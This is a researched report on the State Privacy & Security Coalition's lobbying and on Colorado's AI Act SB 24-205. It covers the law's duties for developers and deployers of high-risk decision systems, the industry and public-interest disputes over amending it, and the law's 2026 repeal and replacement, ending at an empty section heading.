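# The State Privacy & Security Coalition and Colorado's AI Act (SB 24-205)

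## Who the coalition is and what the Colorado law required

The State Privacy & Security Coalition (SPSC) is a lobbying group of more than 30 companies and six trade associations that works on privacy, data-security and AI bills in US state legislatures. One of those bills was Colorado's SB 24-205, often called the Colorado AI Act, which set rules for businesses that build or use AI systems to help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024. Legislators postponed it once, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before its requirements took effect. Few public documents show SPSC's work on the law, including a joint industry letter from May 2024, so the group's better-documented work on privacy bills is the main evidence of how it operates.

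### The coalition and its counsel

SPSC usually opens its letters to legislators with a count of its members, which has been fairly stable. In February 2020, the State Privacy and Security Coalition (2020) told a Maryland Senate committee that it represented 30 companies and eight trade associations. In March 2024, the State Privacy and Security Coalition (2024) told a Vermont House committee that it represented over 30 companies and six associations in retail, telecommunications, technology, cars and payment cards. The State Privacy & Security Coalition (2025) added health care to the list in a letter to Maryland legislators the next year.

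The fullest public list of names comes from an opponent, Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative who has sponsored privacy legislation and who copied the list from SPSC's website. *Response to National Industry Lobbyist Comparison Document* (Priestley, 2026) lists Adobe, Amazon, AT&T, Capital One, Charter, Cox, Dropbox, GM, Google, H&R Block, Humana, McKesson, Meta, RELX, T-Mobile, Target, Verizon, Walgreens and Yahoo, among others, along with the trade associations NetChoice and IAB. *Laboratories of Capture* (Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland, 2026), a critical study for the advocacy group Issue One, also lists Comcast and the trade association TechNet, though neither list is complete.

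NetChoice and TechNet belong to SPSC but also lobby under their own names, as do many of the member companies. A TechNet letter in the Colorado record is therefore not evidence of SPSC's position, even though the same companies may be funding both groups. Sara Love, a Maryland legislator who dealt with several of these groups at once, complained in The Record's *In patchwork of state privacy legislation, tech lobby sees a single battlefield* that this "quadruple-dipping" could make one set of companies look like four.

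Andrew Kingman, SPSC's outside counsel, represents it publicly. Washington State's Public Disclosure Commission (PDC) registers him under his firm, Mariner Strategies, of Manchester-by-the-Sea, Massachusetts. The Washington PDC's *Mariner Strategies* entry lists SPSC as the firm's only employer for every year from 2022 to 2026 and includes a biography describing Kingman's work on privacy and cybersecurity "in all 50 states". He also signs joint letters for SPSC, including one from February 2025 that the California Chamber of Commerce published with the signatures of about a dozen other industry representatives (CalChamber, 2025).

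### How it lobbies

SPSC told Wisconsin's lobbying regulator that it "provides issue matter expertise to policymakers" who want to strengthen state privacy and security laws, according to the State of Wisconsin's *State Privacy and Security Coalition, Inc* register entry. In January 2024, Kingman told The Record that consumers deserve clear rights wherever they live, that businesses need certainty, and that SPSC works with states toward consistent principles in the absence of a federal law. The coalition already preferred uniform rules in 2020, when it testified in Maryland that the federal government was the most appropriate venue for privacy legislation.

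Critics say the group exists to weaken bills. Color of Change's *The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State 'Privacy' Laws* calls SPSC an "industry front group" with a misleading name. R.J. Cross of the consumer group PIRG told The Record that companies formed the coalition in 2008, shortly after Illinois passed a biometric privacy law that lets individuals sue. Cross said SPSC had succeeded in removing such a right to sue, known as a private right of action, in "just about" every state where it lobbied. That is an opponent's estimate, and many other groups lobbied against the same provision, so it is hard to know how much SPSC contributed to the result.

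The two sides disagree less about what SPSC does. It rarely asks legislators to drop a bill. In February 2024, for example, the State Privacy and Security Coalition (2024) opposed a Maryland privacy bill "in its current form" and asked for amendments, but said it hoped to see the bill enacted that year. Love, who sponsored the privacy law that Maryland passed in 2024, later testified that SPSC had handed her a redline of the whole bill that would have turned it into Virginia's law or Delaware's, according to EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund (2025), two consumer advocacy groups. The groups also quote SPSC's objection that an Oregon draft deviated from other states' laws.

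Senator James Maroney, who sponsored Connecticut's 2022 privacy law, acknowledged that he shaped its final compromise in conversation with Kingman, according to Zeng and colleagues. In Utah the same year, another SPSC lobbyist, Anton van Seventer, helped develop the state's privacy bill and described the coalition to a Senate committee as an "in-the-weeds advisor".

SPSC's reported lobbying in Montana is hard to reconcile with its own account that it seeks to standardize state laws rather than dilute them. Zeng and colleagues report that Kingman publicly praised a 2023 bill there while privately urging its sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, to abandon the Connecticut model, and that he advocated that same model in Maryland three months later. (The Record's earlier version of the episode does not name the lobbyist.) A group that wanted only uniform rules would have had little reason to talk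 Montana out of a text it was recommending elsewhere.

Kentucky Senator Whitney Westerfield testified that SPSC, NetChoice and TechNet enlist local chambers of commerce to oppose strong privacy bills, according to EPIC's *State Lawmakers Testify About Industry Influence on Privacy Bills in Vermont Hearing*. CalMatters' *State Privacy and Security Coalition, Inc* database page lists SPSC as opposing four recent California privacy bills and supporting one.

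POLITICO profiled Kingman in September 2024 under the headline "The man quietly rewriting American privacy law", and Priestley calls him the man behind SPSC's national strategy. The scale of SPSC's lobbying is hard to measure, but its disclosed spending is small. Zeng and colleagues found $4,055.50 in Connecticut for 2021–22 and $44,216.66 in Maine over seven months of 2023–24, when two rival privacy bills were pending. Wisconsin's register shows no money or hours for 2025, although it records that SPSC communicated on a privacy bill that September. Member companies report their own lobbying separately, so these totals are a poor guide to the resources behind a position. They are consistent with a group that relies mainly on a lawyer who knows the text of every other state's law.

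### Which systems SB 24-205 covered

The Colorado bill came from the state's Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez. In *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum (a think tank with funding from Amazon, Google and Meta), Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) trace the bill's framework to a Connecticut AI bill by Senator Maroney. Maroney had negotiated the privacy law with Kingman, but neither Rice and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues link SPSC to the drafting of the AI bill.

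A Denver employer buying software to score job applicants would first have asked whether the software was a "high-risk" AI system. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* defined a system as high-risk if, once in use, it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. The bill defined an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, that can influence a physical or virtual environment.

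The law defined a consequential decision as one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a consumer received a service or opportunity in any of eight areas, or on its cost or terms. The areas were education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. "Consumer" meant any Colorado resident, so the term included residents applying for jobs.

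A substantial factor had to be generated by an AI system, assist in making the decision, and be capable of altering the outcome. The definition also included any AI-generated content, prediction or recommendation about a consumer that someone used as a basis for the decision. So the law covered the Denver employer's software even if a recruiter made the final choice, as long as the score could have changed who got the interview.

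The law excluded systems intended for a narrow procedural task and systems intended to detect patterns in past decisions, as long as the latter were not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review. It also excluded a long list of ordinary technologies, including calculators, spreadsheets, spam filters, anti-fraud tools without facial recognition, and chatbots under a policy that bans discriminatory or harmful content. These technologies lost their exclusion if they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one, so a spreadsheet that used AI to rank tenants would have been covered.

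The act addressed algorithmic discrimination, which the legislature defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from using an AI system and disfavors people based on a protected trait such as age, race, disability, sex or religion. The definition excluded testing one's own system for bias and using AI to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity. Rice and colleagues read it as covering both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others. Several of these definitions were later targeted for amendment.

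### What developers and deployers owed

The law placed separate duties on developers and deployers. A developer was a business that built an AI system or intentionally and substantially modified one, meaning it deliberately made a change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. A deployer was a business that used a high-risk system. The Denver employer was a deployer and its software vendor was a developer, though an employer could have become both by reworking the scoring model heavily enough. The law covered only developers and deployers that did business in Colorado, but Rice and colleagues point out that it set no minimum revenue or volume of data, unlike most state privacy laws.

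Developers and deployers each had a duty of reasonable care: they had to guard consumers against any risk of algorithmic discrimination that they knew about or could reasonably have foreseen. A developer's duty covered only risks from the system's intended and contracted uses. A company that met the law's specific requirements and any rules from the attorney general received a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. The state would then have had to show otherwise in an enforcement case.

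For a developer of a high-risk system, the specific requirements were mostly about passing information along:

- It had to give deployers a statement of the system's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses, with documentation of its training data (in summary), limitations, purpose, bias testing and proper monitoring.
- It had to supply, as far as feasible, what a deployer needed for an impact assessment, for instance through model cards (short standardized descriptions of a model).
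- It had to publish a summary of the high-risk systems it offered and how it managed their discrimination risks.
- Within 90 days of learning that a system had caused algorithmic discrimination, or (through its own testing) was reasonably likely to have done so, it had to disclose the known or foreseeable risks to the attorney general and to all known deployers.

It could withhold trade secrets from all of these disclosures.

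Deployers had heavier obligations. A deployer needed a risk management program, which the law measured against a recognized standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and against the deployer's size and the sensitivity of its data. It also had to complete a written impact assessment for each system or comparable set of systems, and repeat it every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, discrimination risks and mitigation, data inputs and outputs, performance metrics, transparency measures and monitoring. The deployer had to keep the records for at least three years after it stopped using the system. It also had to check each system annually for discrimination, describe its systems on its website, and notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering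 that a system had discriminated.

The law exempted some industries that other regulators already supervise. A bank, for example, complied automatically if its examiners applied AI rules at least as strict as Colorado's, including regular audits for discrimination. The law put the burden of proving an exemption on whoever claimed it, so Capital One, which Priestley lists as an SPSC member, would have had to show that its own regulators applied such rules.

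### What consumers could contest, and who enforced the law

Before making a hiring decision, the employer had to tell the job applicant that it was using a high-risk AI system, describe the system in plain language, state its purpose and, where relevant, explain the applicant's existing right under Colorado privacy law to opt out of profiling.

If the employer rejected an applicant, it also had to tell them the principal reasons, including how far the system had contributed, what type of data it had processed and where the data came from. The applicant could correct wrong personal data and appeal. The appeal had to allow human review if technically feasible, unless an appeal was against the person's own interest, for example because delay might endanger life. A separate rule required businesses to disclose that any AI system meant to interact with consumers was AI, whether or not it was high-risk,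 unless that was obvious.

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees were exempt from the risk management program, the impact assessment and its annual review, and the website statement. They still had to use reasonable care, provide the notices, let consumers correct their data and appeal decisions, and report discrimination to the attorney general. The exemption applied only if, for as long as the system was in use, the business did not use its own data to train it, kept to the uses the developer had disclosed, and made available to consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had supplied. Small developers had no equivalent exemption.

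Only the attorney general could enforce the law. Each violation counted as an unfair trade practice, with a penalty of up to $20,000, according to an analysis for the National Association of Attorneys General. A company had a defense if it found and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with the NIST framework and its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognized framework. The attorney general could also write rules on most of the required documents. Individuals could not sue under the act but kept their claims under other laws. SPSC has sought the same limit on private lawsuits in privacy bills, but Rice and colleagues do not trace the provision to any lobby.

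All the main duties were to begin on February 1, 2026, a little over 20 months after Polis signed the law. He had reservations when he signed it, particularly about disparate impact, and said he hoped legislators would use the time to revise it.

### Timeline

- **April 10, 2024:** Rodriguez introduces SB 24-205.
- **May 8, 2024:** The legislature passes the bill.
- **May 17, 2024:** Polis signs it.
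- **May 5, 2025:** SB 25-318, a bill to amend the law, dies in committee.
- **August 2025:** Legislators in special session pass SB 25B-004, which moves the effective date to June 30, 2026.
- **February 1, 2026:** The original effective date passes with no duties in force.
- **May 2026:** Colorado repeals SB 24-205 and replaces it with SB 26-189, a law on automated decision-making technology (the ADMT Act).
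- **January 1, 2027:** SB 26-189 is due to take effect.

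## The case the coalition signed in 2024

In March 2024, a few weeks before Rodriguez introduced SB 24-205, SPSC wrote to Colorado legislators about two privacy bills. Those letters are more specific than anything on record from SPSC alone about the AI law, so they are the best guide to what the coalition probably wanted from that law.

### Two letters from March 2024

HB24-1058 proposed to protect brain and nerve data under the Colorado Privacy Act. The State Privacy & Security Coalition (2024) wrote on March 21 that it opposed the bill without "important definitional amendments". Kingman, who signed for the group, objected that the draft covered data about the peripheral nervous system, which arguably included any observable human action. He doubted that the bill would protect anything the act's existing categories of biometric, genetic and health data did not. He proposed replacement definitions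 that limited "neural data" to direct measurements of nerve activity and "biological data" to data that someone used, or meant to use, to identify a person.

Five days later, the State Privacy and Security Coalition (2024) criticized HB24-1130, a bill on biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans. Kingman complained that its backers had taken "stock legislation" from other states without trying to fit it to Colorado's privacy act and regulations. For example, a proposed right to update one's data duplicated the existing right to correct it, and the bill covered employees although the privacy act did not. He testified "to amend" the bill on March 27, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB24-1130* (2024). Several other witnesses also asked for changes, and the sponsors then delayed the bill to work on amendments.

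EPIC told the same committee that the bill was meant to depart from existing law in some of these ways. The privacy regulations covered biometric identifiers only if a business used them, or intended to use them, for identification. EPIC wanted protection for other biometric identifiers and for workers. Aligning a new bill with existing law may therefore also narrow the bill.

The March 26 letter contains SPSC's only known comment on Colorado AI legislation from before SB 24-205. SPSC said it had not opposed the Colorado Privacy Act, praised the two years of negotiation behind it, and described that session's efforts to expand the act to AI and children's privacy as "potential solutions". This is weak evidence of support for SB 24-205, because Kingman named no AI bill and was drawing a contrast with a bill he disliked. SB 24-205 arrived two weeks later and created separate rules instead of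 expanding the privacy act. It also came largely from another state's bill and covered people in their working lives, two features he had just criticized in HB24-1130.

### SPSC's registration on the AI bill

SPSC did lobby on SB 24-205. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a bill-tracking page that reproduces the state's lobbyist register, lists Kingman's firm, Mariner Strategies, as working on the bill for SPSC from April 1 to June 30, 2024, with the position "Amending".

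The start date, nine days before the bill's introduction, probably has more to do with how lobbyists fill in the form than with early access to the bill. Trade groups for medical devices and biotechnology list the same start date, and one insurance lobbyist's entry begins on June 1, two weeks after Polis signed the bill.

SPSC's "amending" position shows that it wanted changes to the bill, but not which changes. TechNet and Google registered the same position, but so did the ACLU of Colorado. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce registered as opposed, and Consumer Reports was the only group to register in support. Not all of SPSC's member companies took its position. AT&T and T-Mobile only monitored the bill, while Verizon opposed it until May 1 and then switched to amending.

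No testimony by SPSC on the bill has turned up. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB24-205* (2024) lists every witness at the House committee hearing on May 4, and none spoke for SPSC. The written testimony for the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on April 24 includes submissions from CTA, TechNet and the software trade association BSA (2024), but none from SPSC. Someone could still have spoken for SPSC at the Senate hearing, and lobbyists do much of their work in private.

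### The governor's reservations and the joint letter

CTA was among the groups that urged Polis to veto the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Polis signed it on May 17 "with reservations", which he set out in a statement to legislators.

The Security Industry Association's *Misgivings Cloud First-in-Nation Colorado AI Law* quotes the statement at length. Polis wrote that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, but this one regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent". He asked legislators to reexamine having a separate discrimination framework for AI. He would have preferred a federal law that overrode the states' rules. Without one, he wanted industry and other stakeholders to spend the next two years helping to "fine tune the provisions", and he invited legislators to send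 him amendments. In *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, the R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the law, wrote that the statement could almost have been a veto notice.

SPSC and 15 other groups accepted the invitation on May 24. *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), in the copy posted by the American Financial Services Association (AFSA), has signatures from technology, payments, advertising and telehealth groups, the Colorado Hospital Association and a local AI interest group. TechNet, which also signed, is a member of SPSC, so the signatories were not all independent of one another.

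In their letter, the signatories thanked Polis for his concerns and repeated his phrase about an industry "fueling critical technological advancements". They called the bill "not ready for implementation" and wanted amendments to "significantly improve" the law, along with a task force to meet between sessions, like the one in a companion bill, HB24-1468. They neither asked Polis to seek the law's repeal nor mentioned his objection about intent.

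The letter ends with a sample of 11 industry communications on the bill, none of them by SPSC. Seven come from five other signatories: TechNet, Chamber of Progress, the Colorado Hospital Association, the App Association and the Rocky Mountain AI Interest Group. The remaining four are news reports. SPSC may have sent legislators something that the sample omits, but its signature shows only that it accepted the general case, not which arguments it cared about most or whether it wrote any of them.

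### Whether the process was rushed

The signatories said that the bill went through the legislature in less than four weeks, without adequate stakeholder input. It took exactly four weeks, and the Senate committee did not hear it until halfway through (Hall & Evans, *2024 End of Session Report CO Property Casualty Insurance*, 2024).

The text also kept changing. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) page lists nine successful amendments, the last of them on the final day. The Senate Judiciary Committee's amendment of April 24 and Rodriguez's floor amendment of May 2 each replaced the entire bill, so a company that read the bill when it came out would have had to start again twice within a month.

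The drafting had begun much earlier. According to the privacy-law blog Byte Back, lawmakers from nearly 30 states met seven times, starting in the summer of 2023, in a group that Maroney led and the Future of Privacy Forum facilitated. Maroney and Rodriguez then coordinated their bills and circulated a draft to stakeholders before either state's session opened. Maroney filed Connecticut's version, SB 2, in early February and revised it repeatedly after further consultation.

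Industry took part in that earlier work. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, told the Senate committee that Connecticut's AI working group had four representatives from companies and their trade groups but none from unions, civil rights groups or other civil society groups. CDT also said that key parts of the Colorado bill followed model legislation from Workday, an HR software company, "almost verbatim".

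So the complaint is much stronger for a Denver startup or a Colorado hospital than for a national trade group. SPSC was better placed than most signatories to follow the early drafts, because it tracks bills in every state and Kingman had negotiated with Maroney before. No document shows whether it received a draft. The complaint does fit SPSC's praise in March for the slow negotiation of the privacy act. Colorado's attorney general, Weiser (2025), later drew the same comparison in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318 (May 5, 2025)*, saying that SB 24-205 had moved quickly, unlike the privacy act.

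The signatories also claimed that the "overwhelming majority" of their concerns remained unaddressed, though they acknowledged some improvements. The claim is hard to check because the letter does not list all their concerns. The sponsors had made some substantial cuts. Byte Back reports that they dropped a section on general-purpose AI models and removed criminal justice remedies and essential goods and services from the list of consequential decisions. The Security Industry Association, also critical of the law, judged that the high-risk category ended up "considerably narrower than where it started".

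BSA did not sign the letter, but its April requests show roughly how much industry got. The sponsors deleted the general-purpose section, as BSA had asked. They only partly adopted its proposal to limit consequential decisions to whether a person receives a service, since the final law also covered cost and terms. They kept the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, which BSA wanted removed. The result looks mixed, but somewhat better for industry than the letter suggests.

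### Connecticut's failure and the "outlier" argument

Colorado's bill was meant to match one in Connecticut. The sponsors wanted states to pass a consistent law while Congress delayed, according to News From The States' *Colorado lawmakers consider landmark artificial intelligence regulations*. Connecticut's Senate passed its bill, SB 2, on April 24, the day of Colorado's first hearing. Governor Ned Lamont then threatened a veto, and SB 2 died without a House vote when the session ended on May 8, the same day Colorado's legislature passed SB 24-205.

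In the joint letter, the signatories complained that people in Colorado often had to watch Connecticut's amendments to learn what would change in their own bill a week or two later. They also warned that, now that SB 2 had failed, Colorado would be "an outlier" at a unique disadvantage, and quoted Lamont's view that "you shouldn't have one state doing it".

Part of the push to match the two bills had come from industry. In its April testimony, BSA encouraged "continued alignment" with Connecticut and twice recommended copying that state's latest draft. The signatories called the two-state effort a "valiant attempt" to avoid a patchwork of state rules. They were right that Colorado was now acting alone and that a company operating nationally would have had to build a compliance program for one state. But if every legislature waited for another to act first, none would pass anything. The patchwork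 objection is therefore a better argument for a federal law or a joint start date than for changing any particular duty. The bill's sponsors saw going first as an advantage. In a press release from Representative Manny Rutinel, *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), Rodriguez said that Colorado was "leading the way".

The argument was familiar to SPSC, which had long preferred uniform state laws, but it was harder to reconcile with the group's March complaint about legislation imported from other states. SPSC wanted new rules to match both other states' laws and Colorado's own, and a bill drafted jointly with Connecticut could easily match one but not the other.

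### Whether existing law was enough

The signatories argued that employment, anti-discrimination and defamation laws already gave Coloradans "robust protections", whatever technology a business used. Two other groups had developed this point further in documents that SPSC did not sign. TechNet, in a memo to the Senate committee, listed federal agencies with authority over medical software, consumer finance and civil rights, and said that new AI rules should address gaps in existing law. Chamber of Progress (2024) argued in its letter seeking a veto that focusing on AI ignored offline discrimination and that legislators should strengthen consumer and civil rights laws instead.

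CDT gave the most direct reply, testifying that people often do not know AI is evaluating them, so without strong notice requirements they cannot use the rights they already have. A job applicant who receives a form rejection has little reason to suspect a scoring tool, let alone evidence for a claim. Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill* made a similar case for the final text, calling the notice, explanation, correction and appeal "new rights".

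Supporters could also argue that the act addressed unintentional discrimination. The Colorado Sun (2024) explained that other laws protect people from intentional discrimination, while SB 24-205 regulated AI systems regardless of intent. This overstates the difference, because some existing laws, including federal employment law, also cover practices with an unjustified disparate impact. SB 24-205 covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, so it relied partly on existing standards.

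CDT's argument about notice seems the stronger of the two, because it holds even if existing law already prohibits every kind of discrimination that the act covered. But it does not justify the whole law, since a legislature convinced only by that argument could have required notices and explanations without adding risk management programs or a new duty of care. CDT also worried that "reasonable care" and the presumption of compliance might create a weaker standard for discrimination by algorithm than for any other kind.

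### Rulemaking and the later start date

According to the signatories, the attorney general's "broad rulemaking authority" added to the uncertainty for businesses. This power was one of Colorado's additions to the shared draft. Byte Back notes that the law allowed the attorney general to issue rules but did not require it, so companies could not know whether or when rules would come.

Rules can also settle what a vague law means. One person who submitted notes to the Senate committee wanted the attorney general to publish the required form of disclosures in advance, because companies would otherwise not know which records to keep. SPSC had seen the benefit of rules itself, and said in its March 26 letter that it "greatly" respected the same office's work on "detailed and substantive regulations" for the privacy act. SPSC could praise those rules and still worry about ones not yet written,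 but its experience in Colorado suggests that the problem was mostly timing, which an early deadline for the rules could have eased. BSA preferred to put clear requirements in the statute so that broad rulemaking would be unnecessary.

The signatories' last argument was that a delayed start "will not minimize the risks this bill poses". The sponsors had already moved the start date back seven months from July 1, 2025, the date in the introduced bill according to DataGuidance's *Colorado*. Byte Back suggested that the time before the law took effect would give legislators another session to answer the criticism that they had rushed, and noted that California had deferred its own privacy law and amended it in the meantime.

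The signatories welcomed the two years as time to negotiate and objected only to treating the delay as a remedy in itself. They were right that waiting would leave every definition and duty unchanged, so the value of the extra time depended on whether legislators could agree on amendments. In August 2025, with the law still unamended, one signatory, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told Polis that it supported a further postponement for the "additional time" it would give (CCIA, 2025).

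## The disputed definitions and duties

Colorado created the kind of task force that SPSC and its co-signatories had asked for. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1468* (2024) gave it 26 seats, divided among government, business, labor, academia and advocacy groups, and set a deadline of February 1, 2025 for its recommendations. By its December meeting, the task force had competing proposals from trade associations and public-interest groups.

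The main industry text was *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted*, a draft dated December 20, 2024, from the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. It gives a reason beside each proposed change. SPSC is not among its authors, and no document shows that SPSC helped write it or endorsed it. TechNet belongs to SPSC, however, so the draft may reflect what some SPSC members wanted. BSA produced its own marked-up copy of the law, which the Colorado General Assembly posted.

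Thirteen labor, consumer and civil rights groups were on the other side, including the Colorado AFL-CIO, the ACLU of Colorado, CDT, EPIC and Consumer Reports. They made their case in slides titled *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter* and in a shorter letter that the Consumer Federation of America published. Both camps had people on the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force (2024), including Ruthie Barko of TechNet and Matthew Scherer of CDT. Loren Furman also had a seat, and promised in a release from the Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2024) to represent the statewide business community.

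### Algorithmic discrimination and consequential decisions

The three trade groups wanted to define algorithmic discrimination as a violation of state or federal anti-discrimination law. They called the enacted phrase, "unlawful differential treatment or impact", potentially vague and said discrimination should mean the same thing in every statute. Since the treatment or impact already had to be unlawful, the change might have affected few cases. It would have mattered most if a court had read the act to prohibit kinds of disparate impact that no other law prohibited.

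The public-interest groups did not respond directly to this proposal in their slides. They cared more about what companies had to do about discrimination and wanted a ban on selling or using discriminatory systems.

For consequential decisions, the trade groups proposed more specific categories to replace terms they considered vague and too broad:

- "Housing" would have become the purchase or rental of a primary residence.
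- Education would have covered access, admission or enrollment at an educational institution, instead of any "education opportunity".
- Employment decisions would have counted only if they significantly affected hiring, promotion, termination or pay.

The employment change could have excluded software that assigns shifts or sets the pace of work. The public-interest groups listed such algorithmic management among the harms the law should address when it threatens workers' health and safety. They also warned that if the definition of covered decisions were reopened, they would propose a broader one. They preferred a California definition that includes any score or recommendation used to "assist or replace" human discretion, if it materially affects people.

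BSA's redline instead required that a deployer make the decision and that the decision affect a consumer's eligibility for the service or opportunity.

### Substantial factor

The number of systems the law covered depended on its test for a "substantial factor," and the trade groups had not finished their proposed change to that test. The December draft marks the change as pending further review and describes its aim only as clarifying scope.

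The draft would still have narrowed the law. The trade groups wanted to exclude two more kinds of system: those that improve the result of a completed human activity, and those that perform "a preparatory task to an assessment" relevant to a consequential decision. They also wanted to add "other internal business operations tools" to the list of ordinary technologies such as spreadsheets. The preparatory-task exclusion could have been very broad, because much decision software prepares material for a person who makes the final choice.

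BSA proposed changing the test to require that an AI output alter the outcome, whereas under the enacted law it only had to be capable of doing so. BSA also wanted "high-risk" to cover only systems specifically designed, or substantially modified, to make consequential decisions.

The public-interest groups argued that a narrower test would "eviscerate" the law. They built on CDT's earlier point that people often do not know when AI is evaluating them. They said companies have reasons not to disclose it, including the unpopularity of such systems and the risk of regulatory scrutiny. If the law covers only systems that dominate a decision, each company decides privately whether its own system qualifies, so nobody else can challenge a decision that it does not.

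Their example was New York City's ordinance on automated hiring tools, which applies only when a tool effectively replaces or dominates human judgment. They said companies had almost totally ignored the ordinance, citing a study by academic and public-interest researchers. An employer could claim that a person had the final say even if its managers approved whatever the software recommended.

The New York example is useful evidence, but the groups also blamed weak enforcement there, so it cannot show how much of the problem came from the definition. The argument about private self-assessment does not depend on New York, and the trade groups' draft does not address it. A narrow test would have been easier to defend if companies had to report the systems they considered exempt.

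### The duty of reasonable care

The trade groups wanted to limit the developer's duty of reasonable care to known risks, not reasonably foreseeable ones. They said developers would otherwise have to predict how others would use their systems.

The Colorado General Assembly had already limited developers' duty to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination to risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses", so a vendor did not have to guard against a customer who repurposed a hiring tool to screen tenants. Narrowing the duty to known risks mainly affects risks within the intended use. For example, a vendor might train a ranking tool on a company's past hires, most of them men. The tool will foreseeably rank women lower, but the vendor may not know this unless it tests for it, and a duty limited to known risks gives it some incentive not to test.

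The trade groups also wanted to make the presumption of reasonable care conclusive. Under the draft, a company that met the law's specific requirements "shall be deemed" to have used reasonable care, and the attorney general could not rebut that. This would have given companies a lot of certainty, but the duty of care would have added almost nothing to the specific requirements. A company that met them could not have breached the duty, however badly its system performed.

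The draft would also have barred the attorney general from adding requirements by rule. The trade groups argued that open-ended rulemaking power could violate Colorado's nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much lawmaking power legislators can hand over. The public-interest groups wanted the attorney general to keep the rulemaking power in order to interpret and clarify the law.

They objected to the duty for the opposite reason. They said discrimination law generally applies whether or not someone took care, so the duty set the weaker standard that CDT had warned of in April. They thought this was the wrong message when one biased system could violate the rights of thousands or millions of people. In the Consumer Federation of America letter, they also called the law's existing presumptions and defenses "unnecessary and overbroad".

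Neither side liked the compromise in the enacted law, and changing it to satisfy one side would have made it less acceptable to the other. An outright ban on discrimination would have removed the concern about a weaker standard, but it would have made vendors liable for discrimination they could not reasonably have detected.

### Documentation and impact assessments

The trade groups wanted to cut what developers had to give deployers, arguing that several requirements were vague or redundant. They proposed removing dataset cards (short descriptions of training data) from the examples of suitable documentation, because disclosing them could reveal trade secrets. They also wanted Colorado to accept documents that a developer had prepared under another law if they were reasonably similar. The enacted law already allowed this for deployers' impact assessments.

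The public-interest groups wanted more of this information to reach consumers. Their version of the notice would have explained which personal characteristics a system measured, how it measured them and why they were relevant to the decision. They said vendors routinely give prospective customers this information, which, if true, weakens the argument that it is too burdensome or sensitive to share.

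The December draft would have capped deployers' impact assessments at one a year, even after a substantial modification. An employer that completed its assessment in January and substantially changed the system in February could have waited almost a year, instead of 90 days, before assessing the new version. The draft would also have raised the threshold for a substantial modification, from a change that created any new foreseeable risk of discrimination to one that materially increased a known risk.

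The trade groups also wanted deployers to keep each assessment for three years from its completion, not from the system's final use. They said companies upgrade systems continuously, so the date of "final deployment" was uncertain and might be far off. That is a fair point about the wording, but under their proposal a company that used one system for ten years could discard the early assessments long before anyone noticed a pattern in its decisions.

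The public-interest groups focused on what the assessments covered. They wanted companies to test whether a system was valid, meaning that it measured what it was supposed to measure. A hiring test that produces random scores may not discriminate against any group, but employers who use it still reject applicants for no good reason. The groups also wanted assessments to consider limits on accessibility for disabled or pregnant people, deceptive trade practices, invasions of privacy and violations of labor law.

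### Reports to the attorney general and consumer appeals

Besides requiring companies to report discrimination, the enacted law let the attorney general demand documents, including impact assessments, without first suspecting a violation.

The trade groups wanted to end both arrangements. The attorney general would have needed "reasonable cause" to believe that a company had violated the law before requesting its documents. The company would then have had 90 days to respond, with a possible 45-day extension. The groups said this matched other compliance regimes, in which companies keep records and hand them over during an investigation. They added that requiring a company to report itself for discrimination might be "legally problematic". *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, Champoux's (2024) slides for the three groups, lists the removal of self-reporting among their key proposals. Developers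 would apparently still have had to warn deployers, but only about risks they had not already disclosed.

The redline from BSA, the national software association, also removed the self-reports, but it kept the attorney general's power to request documents without showing cause. The Colorado groups asked for more than BSA did on this point.

The trade groups also wanted to replace a consumer's right to appeal an adverse decision with an opportunity to report concerns to the attorney general, who could use the reports to spot trends and decide whom to investigate. This would have made enforcement depend heavily on consumers' complaints. A rejected applicant sees only one decision and cannot tell whether a system rejects older applicants more often than younger ones. The company may have that evidence, but the draft would not have required it to volunteer it. The attorney general could still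 have found such patterns, but only if enough people complained.

The public-interest groups considered the explanation and the right to a human appeal among the law's strongest provisions. They wanted explanations to be "actionable", citing Minnesota's privacy law, which entitles people to learn what they could have done to get a different decision.

The sides also disagreed about enforcement. The trade groups wanted companies to have 90 days to cure a violation before the attorney general could sue. The public-interest groups thought the law's existing defense for companies that cured violations was too generous. They wanted to limit it to inadvertent violations that affected fewer than 100 consumers and that reasonable diligence could not have uncovered. They also wanted individuals and local district attorneys to be able to sue.

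### Trade secrets

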